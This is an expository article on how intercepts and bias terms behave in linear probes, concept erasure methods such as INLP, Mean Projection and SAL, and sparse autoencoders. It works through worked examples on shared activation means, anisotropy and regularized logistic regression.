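# Intercepts and bias terms in linear probes, concept erasure and sparse autoencoders

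## Linear maps, affine maps and the mean that activations share

Intercepts and bias terms are constants that a statistical model or neural network adds to a weighted sum. In interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, they appear in three common tools. A linear probe predicts a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a network's internal numbers. A concept eraser edits those numbers so that a probe can no longer predict the property. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a sum of a few learned patterns. "Offset" is the general term for the constants in these tools. How much an offset matters depends on where the network's internal numbers lie, which is usually far from zero.

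### Activations, means and spread

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token is represented by a list of d numbers, its activation x = (x₁, …, x_d). In Meta's open model Llama-2-7B, d is 4,096. If d were 2, each activation could be plotted as a point on graph paper. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the dot product v·x = v₁x₁ + … + v_d x_d measures how far x extends along v. Much interpretability work looks for directions that correspond to concepts, on the hypothesis that a network marks a sentence as formal, for example, by moving its activations in a particular direction.

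The shared mean μ is the coordinate-by-coordinate average of the activations of many tokens. If every token has one of two labels, such as happy or sad, averaging the activations within each label gives two class means, and subtracting one from the other gives the difference of class means. When the two classes are equally frequent, μ is the midpoint of the two class means.

The variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and zero if they have no linear relation. The covariance matrix Σ is the d-by-d table of these numbers, and the variance along any direction v is vᵀΣv.

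Centering subtracts μ from every activation, which moves their mean to the origin. Distances between points, differences between class means and the covariance matrix Σ stay the same. Quantities measured from the origin change, including the length of an activation and the cosine similarity between two activations. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Whitening centers the data and then rescales it, for example with Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), so that every direction has variance 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated. If the coordinates are already uncorrelated, this formula divides each centered coordinate by its standard deviation.

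### Linear and affine maps

A linear map takes x to Px, where P is a fixed matrix, so it always sends the origin to the origin. An affine map takes x to Px + b, where b is a fixed vector, so it sends the origin to b. The function y = mx + c is called linear in school algebra, but under these definitions it is affine, and linear only when c = 0. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, F = 1.8C + 32, is affine but not linear, because 0 °C becomes 32 °F. Temperature differences convert by the linear part alone, because the 32 cancels, so a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 18 °F.

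Affine maps often arise from centering. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) map activations for one programming language, L, into the region occupied by activations for another, P. They subtract the mean of L's activations, rotate, and add the mean of P's: φ(x) = (x − μ_L)R + μ_P. This expands to xR + (μ_P − μ_L R), a linear map plus a constant. The constant is zero only if R maps μ_L to μ_P, which is impossible when the two means differ in length, because rotations preserve length.

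In a linear probe, the offset is the intercept b in the score w·x + b, which sets how far the class boundary lies from the origin. In a concept eraser, which aims to leave nothing a linear predictor can use, the offset is a constant added after the matrix multiplication to keep the shared mean in place. In a sparse autoencoder, it is a vector that the autoencoder subtracts from x before encoding and adds back after decoding.

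For probes that predict a number by least squares, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give the best constant as b = f̄ − Wᵀā, where ā is the average activation, f̄ the average target and W the matrix of weights. The prediction Wᵀa + b then becomes f̄ + Wᵀ(a − ā), so fitting a constant is equivalent to centering the data first. This also holds with a penalty on large weights, provided the penalty does not apply to b.

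### Why the shared mean is large

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives a toy case in which one dimension sits near 1,000 on every input while the others vary around zero with standard deviation 1. The mean has length 1,000 and carries no information about any token, while the varying part has a length of about 64 in 4,096 dimensions. Two random activations therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.996, whatever their tokens.

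Real networks show a milder version of this behavior. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, examined the residual stream of four large open models: Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. In every model they found a few fixed dimensions, which they call residual sinks, whose values were large on most tokens and did not depend on the input text. The clearest is dimension 1423 in Qwen3-235B and dimension 1572 in Qwen3-Next, although no activation in Qwen3-Next exceeds 38.5.

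Their explanation involves RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root-mean-square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. One very large coordinate raises the divisor and shrinks all the others. The learned weight for the large coordinate can be as low as 0.006, against an average near 1, so little of it reaches the next computation. A residual sink would then control the scale of the rest of the activation.

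Qiu and colleagues tested this on 2-billion-parameter models. Replacing the normalization with a function that treats each coordinate separately cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 73, but raised the final loss (the model's prediction error) from 1.964 to 2.216. Clipping activations at 1,000 raised the loss slightly, and clipping at 100 made training diverge. A small learned gate that rescales activations directly worked better. In a model with gated attention, it lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. This suggests that large values shrink when another component can do the rescaling. But the largest activations include spikes on single tokens, so these figures do not isolate the shared mean.

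Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) isolate the shared mean in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*. They tracked R, the length of μ divided by the root-mean-square length of the activations, through the training of Qwen3-0.6B. R generally grew during training, most of all in the early and middle layers. In a deep layer late in training, the mean had a cosine of about 0.99 with the leading singular direction, the direction that accounts for the most squared length. They also measured the mean's share of each squared entry among the largest 0.1% of individual entries. In deep layers, the median share rose from almost nothing to about 95%, so many apparent outliers in that model come mostly from the shared mean.

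It is less clear why training produces such a mean. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reviews proposals that attribute it to the dynamics of self-attention or to the Adam optimizer, the usual algorithm for updating a network's weights. The optimizer seems to matter for outliers in general. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens without Adam, and that model lacks the usual outliers. This is only one model, but it suggests that large outliers come partly from the training recipe.

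Large outliers on a few tokens differ from a mean that all tokens share. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. They stay nearly constant across inputs and act as bias terms, but in LLaMA2-7B they occur only at the starting token and at the first period or line break. Suppose one token in a thousand has the value 1,000 in some dimension and the rest have 0. The mean of that dimension is 1 and its standard deviation is about 32. If every token had the value 1,000, the mean would be 1,000 and the standard deviation zero.

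Whether large values appear on every token or only on the first affects any measurement of spread. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that near-constant large values can dominate the length of activations while adding little variance. That is true of values present on every token, but large values confined to the first token add a lot of variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction held 97% of the variance in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the share fell to 3% when the first token was excluded. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7% without the first token, so excluding that token does not always stop one direction from dominating the variance.

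### How large it is in language models

As *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts, Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that word vectors share a dominant mean direction, and that subtracting the mean and a few leading components improved results on downstream tasks. Ethayarajh found in 2019 that activations in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 also crowd into a narrow cone. This crowding is usually called anisotropy, and it is usually measured by the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations.

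The average cosine between activations roughly measures the size of their mean. Two independently chosen activations can be written as μ + u and μ + v, where μ is the mean and u and v average to zero. Their dot product is μ·μ + μ·v + u·μ + u·v, and the last three terms average to zero. If all activations have roughly the same length, the average cosine is therefore about R², the squared length of the mean divided by the average squared length of the activations.

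Diera and colleagues divided the length of the mean activation by the average length of the activations and got 0.92 to 0.97 across the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The square of this ratio, 0.85 to 0.94, is close to the average cosines they measured, 0.84 to 0.95. For CodeLlama-7B, the ratio is 0.85 to 0.99, its square is 0.72 to 0.98, and the measured cosines are 0.74 to 0.97. Each of their vectors is an average over all tokens of a program, which cancels much of what is particular to single tokens, so the ratio and the cosines would probably be lower for individual tokens.

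Other models vary widely. Holmström and colleagues tabulate examples with average cosines of 0.86 in BLOOM-560M, 0.95 in BLOOM-7.1B and 0.99 in both Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports anisotropy values for twelve models, from 0.49 in a version of Mistral 7B to 0.997 in Gemma-3 1B. In GPT-2, the shared mean is shorter than the spread, as measured by the ratio that Simon and colleagues use, the outlier severity γ. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the largest individual activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo. A result about offsets from one model may well not carry over to another.

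Centering activations, which means subtracting their shared mean, removes most of the similarity between them. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compared single-token activations in three models that generate both text and images. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) compared the centers of clusters of activations in Pythia-160m, a small language model.

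| Model | Vectors compared | Average cosine, raw | After centering | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | text tokens | 0.75 | 0.17 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Emu3.5 | text tokens | 0.36 | 0.15 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Liquid | text tokens | 0.51 | 0.09 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Pythia-160m | cluster centers | 0.362 | 0.002 | *Ablating Archetypes* |

The remainder of 0.09 to 0.17 in the three image-and-text models arises because Zeng and colleagues subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean. After that subtraction, text tokens still share half the difference between the two means, and image tokens share the same half with the opposite sign. The average cosine between a text token and an image token in UniAR is therefore negative, at −0.17. The mean depends on the dataset, so a different mixture of inputs gives a different center.

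The choice of center made no difference to the steering vectors in the same experiments. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations to change a model's output. Zeng and colleagues computed each one as a difference of class means, so any constant in both means cancels, just as the 32 in the Fahrenheit conversion cancels in a temperature difference.

### What LayerNorm centers

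Many networks contain a step called LayerNorm, which centers each vector across its own coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation, as the derivation in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) sets out. It computes the mean it subtracts separately for each vector, so it does not subtract the mean that activations share.

Suppose two tokens have activations (9, 1, 1, 1) and (10, 2, 0, 0). Each has a coordinate average of 3, which LayerNorm subtracts to give (6, −2, −2, −2) and (7, −1, −3, −3). Each token's coordinates now sum to zero, but the average over the two tokens is (6.5, −1.5, −2.5, −2.5), far from the origin. Dividing each token by its own standard deviation does not move that average to the origin. A dimension that is high on every token before LayerNorm is generally still high on every token afterwards.

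Simon and colleagues found that normalizing each token in real activations multiplied the ratio of the mean's length to the spread by a median of 2.5 across the layers of GPT-2 and by 1.1 in ESM3, a protein model. The ratio rose because normalizing removes differences in length between tokens, which had inflated the spread. Most open-weight language models since 2023 do not center activations across coordinates. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the families that use RMSNorm, which only rescales.

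### An example in two dimensions

We can follow an offset through each tool by hand using a small artificial dataset with two coordinates and two equally frequent classes, A and B.

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of class A | 10 | 4 |
| Mean of class B | 10 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the noise, both classes | 5 | 0.5 |
| Shared mean | 10 | 3 |

The two coordinates have independent noise. Only the second separates A from B. The first represents a dimension with a high mean and no information about the class, though it is noisier than the near-constant dimensions of real networks.

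A probe, an eraser or a sparse autoencoder for data like these can include the constant or leave it out. The question is which results change without it.

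## Before neural probes: what a classifier's intercept absorbs

A linear probe is an ordinary regression or classifier that takes activations as its input. Most of what its intercept does therefore follows from statistics older than neural probing, and you can check it by hand in the two-dimensional example.

### Moving the data changes only the intercept

Least squares chooses weights w and an intercept b to minimize the average of (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)², where yᵢ is the target for example i. The best intercept, as in the formula from Emneby and colleagues, makes the errors average to zero:

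b = ȳ − w·μ,

where ȳ is the average target. Fitting it gives the same w as centering both the targets and the activations first.

Adding the same vector c to every activation changes the mean to μ + c but leaves each difference xᵢ − μ unchanged, so w stays the same. The new intercept is ȳ − w·(μ + c), which equals b − w·c. With w and this intercept, every shifted activation gets exactly the score it had before, so any loss that depends only on scores and labels is also unchanged. The argument therefore applies beyond squared error, including to logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability. Like the centering result, it still holds with a penalty on w, but not with one on b.

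If class A in the example is labelled +1 and class B −1, least squares gives w = (0, 0.8) and b = −2.4, so the score is zero where the second coordinate equals 3. Adding 100 to that coordinate of every activation would change b to −82.4 and move the boundary to 103, but the weights would stay the same.

### Midpoints and class frequencies

Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1936, has an intercept with an explicit formula. It assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and one covariance matrix S for both. S describes the spread within a class. The matrix Σ describes the spread of all activations together, including the gap between the classes. If the classes have frequencies π₁ and π₀, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of class 1 at a point x, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of class 0:

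log(π₁/π₀) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ₀).

The quadratic term ½xᵀS⁻¹x appears once with each sign and cancels, because both classes share S. What remains is w·x + b, with

w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

b = −½(μ₁ + μ₀)ᵀS⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) + log(π₁/π₀).

The long term in b equals −w·m, where m is the midpoint of the class means. It cancels the effect of the data's location on the score, and changes by −w·c when all the data move by c. The term log(π₁/π₀) favors the more frequent class and is zero when the classes are equally frequent. It does not depend on the data's location.

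In the example, S has 25 and 0.25 on its diagonal, the squares of the two standard deviations. The difference of class means is (0, 2), so w = (0, 2/0.25) = (0, 8). The midpoint is (10, 3), so b = −24 and the boundary is again at 3. Each class mean lies two standard deviations from the boundary, and the error rate is 2.3%.

Suppose A becomes nine times as frequent as B. The intercept rises by log 9, about 2.2, to −21.8, and the boundary falls to 21.8/8, or about 2.73. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the same rule for a single coordinate with unit variance, placing the boundary at the midpoint between the means plus a log-frequency term divided by the distance between them. The shifted boundary misclassifies more of B (7.3%) and less of A (0.5%). The overall error rate is 1.2%, compared with 2.3% for a boundary left at 3.

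Unequal class frequencies also limit what centering can do. At 9:1, the shared mean of the second coordinate is 3.8, close to the mean of A. A probe that centers the activations and then uses no intercept puts its boundary at 3.8 and mislabels about a third of A, for an overall error rate of 31%. The least-squares result still holds, because it requires centering the targets too. With ±1 labels at 9:1, the targets average 0.8, and the probe has to add that constant back. Even then, least squares puts the boundary at about 2.44, while discriminant analysis puts it at 2.73. Least squares finds the same direction as discriminant analysis at any class frequencies, but the same boundary only when the classes are equally frequent.

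Most probing work avoids the frequency term by balancing its data. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for instance, measures the accuracy of the discriminant-analysis direction using 5,000 examples of each class and a boundary halfway between the two classes' average scores. Logistic regression does not need the Gaussian assumption, but it gives the same result when the assumption holds. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that with unlimited data and equal class covariances, logistic regression finds the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

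### What changes without an intercept

Least squares without an intercept minimizes the average of (y − w·x)². Setting the derivative to zero gives weights equal to the inverse of the average of xxᵀ, multiplied by the average of xy. The average of xxᵀ is Σ + μμᵀ. With balanced ±1 labels, ȳ is zero and the average of xy is the covariance Cov(x,y), which is half the difference of class means. So

with an intercept, w = Σ⁻¹Cov(x,y);

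without one, w₀ = (Σ + μμᵀ)⁻¹Cov(x,y).

Without the intercept, the fit treats the squared mean as if it were variance. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for inverting a matrix plus a product of two vectors, shows how far apart the two answers are:

w₀ = w − [μᵀΣ⁻¹Cov(x,y) / (1 + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)] Σ⁻¹μ.

The numerator μᵀΣ⁻¹Cov(x,y) equals μ·w, which is −b when the labels are balanced. Leaving out the intercept therefore changes the weights exactly when the fitted intercept is nonzero. The change also alters their direction unless the mean μ is parallel to the difference of class means, in which case w₀ is shorter than w but points the same way. The result is similar for unbalanced labels, where w₀ = w + [b / (1 + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)] Σ⁻¹μ, with b = ȳ − w·μ.

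In the example, Σ has 25 and 1.25 on its diagonal, because the gap between the classes adds 1 to the variance of the second coordinate. Adding μμᵀ gives a matrix with rows (125, 30) and (30, 10.25), and Cov(x,y) is (0, 1). The solution w₀ is about (−0.079, 0.328), which is proportional to (−0.24, 1) and 13.5° away from the correct direction (0, 1).

The score −0.24x₁ + x₂ averages 1.6 for class A and −0.4 for class B, with a standard deviation of √(0.24² × 25 + 0.25) = 1.3 in both classes. With a boundary at zero, the probe misclassifies 11% of A and 38% of B, or 24% overall, compared with 2.3% for a probe with an intercept. Moving the boundary to the midpoint score of 0.6 after fitting only reduces the error rate to 22%, so almost all of the added error comes from the probe's direction.

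The first coordinate carries no information about the class, so it may seem odd that it gets any weight. It gets weight because it averages 10. Multiplied by −0.24, it contributes −2.4 on average, which partly replaces the constant of −3 that this score needs. It is a poor replacement, because its noise comes along with it. How poor depends on the mean and spread of that coordinate, as the same calculation shows for other values:

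| Mean of first coordinate | Its standard deviation | Tilt without an intercept | Error rate without an intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0° | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 13.5° | 24% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 16.7° | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.2° | 2.3% |

A coordinate with a mean of 0 cannot replace the constant. The direction is right, but the boundary passes through the origin and nearly every activation falls on the A side. With a mean of 10 and little noise, the coordinate replaces the constant well enough that the error rate barely rises, but the direction is further off than before. A coordinate near 1,000 needs a weight of only −0.003 to replace the constant, so neither the direction nor the error rate gets noticeably worse.

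The last row resembles the near-constant, very large dimensions in some language models, and it may explain why researchers who leave out the intercept often see no harm. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) trains probes on language-model activations with b = 0 for simplicity and reports no apparent effect on performance. But in the third row, the probe's direction turns by almost 17° while its accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, so accuracy alone would not reveal the change. The risk in *The Shape of Beliefs* is probably smaller, because it steers with differences between the weight vectors of two classes. Under least squares, each weight vector shifts along Σ⁻¹μ in proportion to its own missing intercept, so their difference shifts only in proportion to the difference between the two intercepts. This holds only approximately for the paper's probes, which use a softmax loss.

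The same practice appeared earlier outside interpretability. LIBLINEAR, a widely used library for large linear classifiers, has no intercept by default. Fan, Chang and colleagues (2008) justify this in *LIBLINEAR* by saying that classifiers for high-dimensional data are known to perform similarly with and without one. They demonstrate the library on text-classification problems, one with more than a million features. With that many features, some combination can often approximate a constant. But their claim is about predictions, and a user who only wants predictions has no reason to care whether the classifier's direction is tilted.

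### Sampling one class more heavily

Probing datasets rarely contain a concept at the same rate as ordinary text. To detect a rare concept, researchers typically collect equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Epidemiologists have long done the same in case-control sampling, where they study patients with a disease alongside a similar number of people without it.

Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, show why sampling the two classes at different rates can be harmless. Suppose a researcher keeps each example of class 1 with probability a₁ and each example of class 0 with probability a₀. By Bayes' rule, the odds of class 1 among the kept examples are a₁/a₀ times the original odds at every x. The log-odds therefore shift by the constant log(a₁/a₀). If the original log-odds were w·x + b, the new ones are w·x + b + log(a₁/a₀), so only the intercept changes.

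Epidemiologists usually cite Prentice and Pyke's *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (1979), which showed that a researcher can fit the ordinary logistic model to case-control data as if the data came from following people forward in time, and still get valid odds ratios and standard errors. According to King and Zeng, economists credit a 1977 paper by Manski and Lerman, who in turn credit an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

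To recover probabilities for the original population, the researcher subtracts the shift. If class 1 makes up a fraction τ of the population and p of the sample, the corrected intercept in King and Zeng is

b − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (p/(1 − p))].

This correction can be large. Their data contain 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries since the Second World War, and the pair was at war in 1,042 of them. A sample with every war and an equal number of peaceful pairs would need an intercept correction of ln(302,772/1,042), or about 5.7. For a probe trained on balanced data to detect a concept that occurs in 1% of tokens, the correction is ln 99, or about 4.6. If the balanced probe assigns a token a 90% probability, the odds are 9 to 1, and dividing by 99 gives corrected odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. The correction does not change the ranking of tokens, so a researcher who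 only wants the direction or the ranking can skip it.

Correcting the intercept works only if selection is random within each class. King and Zeng give the example of comparing cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of the general population. The patients also differ in whether they seek care and get tested, so the shift from selection depends on x, and the weights absorb part of it. A probing dataset that takes positives from one source and negatives from another has the same problem, which no intercept correction can fix.

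The model also has to be correctly specified, meaning that the true log-odds are a linear function of x plus a constant. Fithian and Hastie construct an example in which they are not. Half of a population eats oatmeal, and 10% have a family history of a rare disease. Oatmeal lowers the log-odds of disease from −5 to −10 among people without the history, but raises the log-odds from −4 to −1 among people with it. A logistic regression with one coefficient for oatmeal and one for family history cannot represent both effects, because it fits the same oatmeal effect to both groups.

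In the full population, almost no one without the family history gets the disease, so errors in that group's log-odds add little to the loss. The compromise oatmeal coefficient, 1.4, therefore mostly reflects the group with the history. Balanced sampling raises all four log-odds by about 3.8. This makes the disease common enough among people without the history that their log-odds noticeably affect the fit, and the coefficient changes sign, to −0.83.

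Changing the class balance can also change the boundary direction in less contrived data. Fithian and Hastie show this with two Gaussian classes that have unequal covariance matrices, so the quadratic terms don't cancel and the true log-odds are curved. Classes of real activations could easily differ in spread too, so a probe direction fitted on balanced data may differ from one fitted on data with natural class frequencies. The size of the difference for typical probes has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the theory.

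One remedy is to weight each sampled example by its class's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is τ/p for class 1 and (1 − τ)/(1 − p) for class 0. With enough data, this recovers the best linear fit for the full population even when the model is wrong, but the estimates are noisier. Fithian and Hastie instead start from a rough pilot model and keep each example with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it, which drops most of the examples the pilot already predicts well. They then fit a model to the remaining examples and add the pilot's weights and intercept to the fitted ones. If the model is correct and the pilot is consistent and fitted to independent data, the variance in large samples is exactly twice that of a fit to all the data.

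Even with random sampling at natural frequencies, logistic regression sets the intercept too low in small samples with rare positives, though this is a smaller problem. King and Zeng approximate the bias in the intercept as (π − 0.5)/(nπ(1 − π)) for n examples with a fraction π of positives, in a simplified case with one feature and a known slope. For 1,000 examples of which 10 are positive, that is about −0.05, which lowers the estimated odds by 5%. For balanced data the formula gives zero.

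### When the solver penalizes the intercept

Probes often have thousands of weights and few examples, so most solvers add a penalty on large weights. Some also penalize the intercept, which makes the probe depend on the location of the data.

When a user asks for an intercept, LIBLINEAR adds a feature with a constant value B. The intercept is B times the weight on this feature. Fan and colleagues note that this weight is penalized like every other weight. Since version 2.40, users can exempt it from the penalty with some of the solvers. According to the LIBLINEAR FAQ, users can get the same effect in certain solvers by editing the code, but this is difficult for solvers that work on the dual form of the problem.

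The simplest case is a logistic regression with only an intercept, fitted to 100 examples, 5 of them positive. Without a penalty, the predicted probability is 5%, because the best intercept always makes the average prediction equal the observed frequency. Adding a penalty of b²/2 to the summed loss moves the intercept from −2.94 to −2.51 and raises the prediction to 7.5%. A penalty ten times as strong raises it to 19%. The penalty pulls the intercept toward zero, which corresponds to a prediction of 50%. With 1,000 examples, 50 of them positive, the weaker penalty gives 5.3%, so more data reduces the distortion.

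In *biased predictions in logistic regression* (2016), a user on the scikit-learn mailing list reported fitting 1,000 regularized regressions, most with success rates below 5%, that consistently predicted more successes than the training data contained. The intercept looked too high in a model the user inspected, and the bias went away with weaker regularization. The likely cause is that the penalty also applied to the intercept, because penalizing only the other weights would have left the average prediction equal to the observed rate.

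On uncentered data, the penalty distorts the direction too. Add λb² to the mean squared error of a least-squares probe with balanced ±1 labels. For given weights, the best intercept is now −w·μ/(1 + λ), which falls short of cancelling the mean. Working through the algebra gives weights of (Σ + tμμᵀ)⁻¹Cov(x,y), where t = λ/(1 + λ). A penalized intercept thus lies between a free intercept (t = 0) and none (t = 1). In the example:

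| Penalty λ on the intercept | Tilt of the direction | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.6° | 6.8% |
| 1 | 11.3° | 21% |
| No intercept | 13.5° | 24% |

Here λ is the penalty per example. If a solver adds a fixed penalty to a summed loss, λ shrinks as the dataset grows, and with many examples the tilt may be negligible. But probes do sometimes use strong penalties. On Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues found that a penalty of 10,000 with 8,000 prompts, or 1.25 per prompt, gave the direction that best changed the model's output as intended. They exempt the intercept from the penalty. If they had penalized it too, the best intercept for any given weights would have been less than half as large.

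A larger constant feature weakens the penalty's effect on the intercept. If B is ten times larger, the weight can be ten times smaller for the same intercept, which makes the squared penalty a hundred times smaller. An activation dimension that stays near 1,000 on every token works as such a feature, so the solver can reach almost the right intercept with almost no penalty. Centering the activations before fitting is more dependable. In least squares with balanced classes, centering makes the best intercept zero, so the penalty has nothing to shrink. With rare classes, the frequency term remains, and the penalty still pulls predictions toward 50%.

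Many probes inherit these choices from scikit-learn. According to the documentation of its *LogisticRegression*, the LIBLINEAR solver was the default until version 0.22 and is the only solver there that treats the intercept as a penalized feature. The documentation advises users to raise the constant, `intercept_scaling`, to reduce the effect. The development version in December 2026 deprecates both the solver and the setting from version 1.10, with removal planned for 1.12. Until the solver is removed, probing code that selects it by name still penalizes the intercept.

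## 2020 to 2023: from projection through the origin to affine concept erasure

Developers may use concept erasure for fairness, for example to make a hiring model ignore gender. Researchers also use it to find out what a model relies on. In amnesic probing, they erase a property such as part of speech from a language model's activations and measure how much worse the model then predicts words. Both uses need an edit that removes the concept and changes little else.

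The main concept erasure methods of 2020 to 2022 used linear maps, so they removed the concept's component as measured from the origin, even when the activations lay far from it. *LEACE* (2023) introduced an affine eraser, which adds a constant to keep the overall mean of the activations unchanged. The constant doesn't change what a newly trained probe can predict, but it can make the edit much smaller.

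### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, erase a concept by training classifiers and deleting whatever they use. For a concept with two classes, their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Replace each activation x with x − (w·x)w. This is an orthogonal projection. It moves x by the shortest route to the plane of points where w·x = 0, which is the nullspace of w.
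3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and repeat, until no classifier beats guessing the most common class.

The rounds combine into a single matrix P, and the eraser maps x to Px.

INLP discards each classifier's intercept. A classifier with intercept b has its boundary where w·x + b = 0, but the plane in step 2 is parallel to that boundary and passes through the origin. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) note in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that INLP's classifier returns a vector and one other number, "which we may ignore".

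Ignoring the intercept is safe if the only aim is to defeat new probes, because a new probe fits its own intercept. It is less safe for any component that keeps its old weights. In the two-dimensional example, discriminant analysis gave w = (0, 8) and an intercept of −24, with the boundary at 3. INLP sets the second coordinate to 0 for every activation, so a new probe can't use it to separate A from B. But the old probe now outputs −24 for every activation, which gives each one a probability close to 1 of belonging to B. Zero is four standard deviations below even the mean of B, so the edit makes every activation look like an extreme member of B instead of making it neutral, as intended.

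The later layers of a language model also have fixed weights, so they cannot adapt to the shift. Ravfogel and colleagues avoided this problem in their fairness experiments by retraining the final layer on the projected activations.

One round of INLP is rarely enough. If the classifier's weight vector w makes an angle θ with the difference of class means, the projection leaves a gap of sin θ times the original. At 30°, half the gap remains in another direction, where the next classifier can detect it. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors, using 7,500 male-biased words, 7,500 female-biased words and a set of neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two genders fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still recovered gender 85% of the time, as expected, since INLP targets only linear information.

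The LessWrong post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* shows the same weakness inside a language model. The experiment erased gender between layers 23 and 24 of a 48-layer GPT-2. Removing a single classifier's direction lowered the accuracy of a new classifier only from 95% to 90% and barely changed the model's text. RLACE, a 2022 method that trains the projection and a classifier against each other, found a different direction, whose cosine similarity with the first was 0.6. Removing it lowered accuracy to about 50%, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" fitted better. In a comment on the post, Ravfogel explained that RLACE had begun as an attempt to prove INLP optimal, but that INLP turned out not to be optimal for classification.

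### Mean Projection and Spectral Attribute Removal

Haghighatkhah and colleagues introduced Mean Projection, which uses the difference between the two class means, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. It scales w to length 1 and projects once along it, making the class means coincide. With n classes, it needs n − 1 projections. On the GloVe vectors, one projection was as effective as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. With male, female and neutral words as three classes, linear classifiers had about 34% accuracy after Mean Projection and 35% after INLP, both close to chance.

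INLP did better on some other measures, including how well similarities between word vectors match human judgments (a correlation of 0.489 against 0.373). But Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that following Mean Projection with projections along random directions gave the same improvement. That suggests the improvement came from the number of projections and had little to do with gender.

Mean Projection has no constant either. Its plane passes through the origin, so in the example it also sends every second coordinate to 0.

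Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), from Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, starts from a table of how each activation dimension varies with each label. A singular value decomposition of the table finds the directions in activation space that vary most strongly with the labels, and SAL projects them out. Shao and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" that activations and labels have mean zero, and they compute the table as the average of xzᵀ, where z is the vector of labels. If the data are not centered, that average is not the covariance:

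average of xzᵀ = Cov(X,Z) + μz̄ᵀ,

where z̄ is the average label vector. The extra term brings in the shared mean.

In the example, suppose z is one-hot, with one entry per class, equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The uncentered table then has columns (5, 2) and (5, 1), each half of its class mean. The leading direction lies within 0.2° of the shared mean (10, 3). Projecting out this direction only reduces the gap between the class means from 2 to 1.91. The class difference appears only in the second direction.

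Something like this may have happened in Shao and colleagues' experiments. On GloVe vectors, removing the first direction did not affect a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender, while removing two lowered it to 50.2%. A centered table for two classes has only one direction to remove, because its two columns are negatives of each other. If the labels were one-hot and the vectors uncentered, the first direction was probably close to the shared mean. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe a similar problem in an independent method, which needs one extra projection because it sends the class means to the origin instead of to each other.

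All three methods use orthogonal projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues call the "least harming linear operation" because it moves each point to the nearest point in the target plane. This is true for a given plane, but erasure doesn't require a particular one. The plane can be moved away from the origin by adding an offset, and it can be tilted.

### Linear guardedness and equal class means

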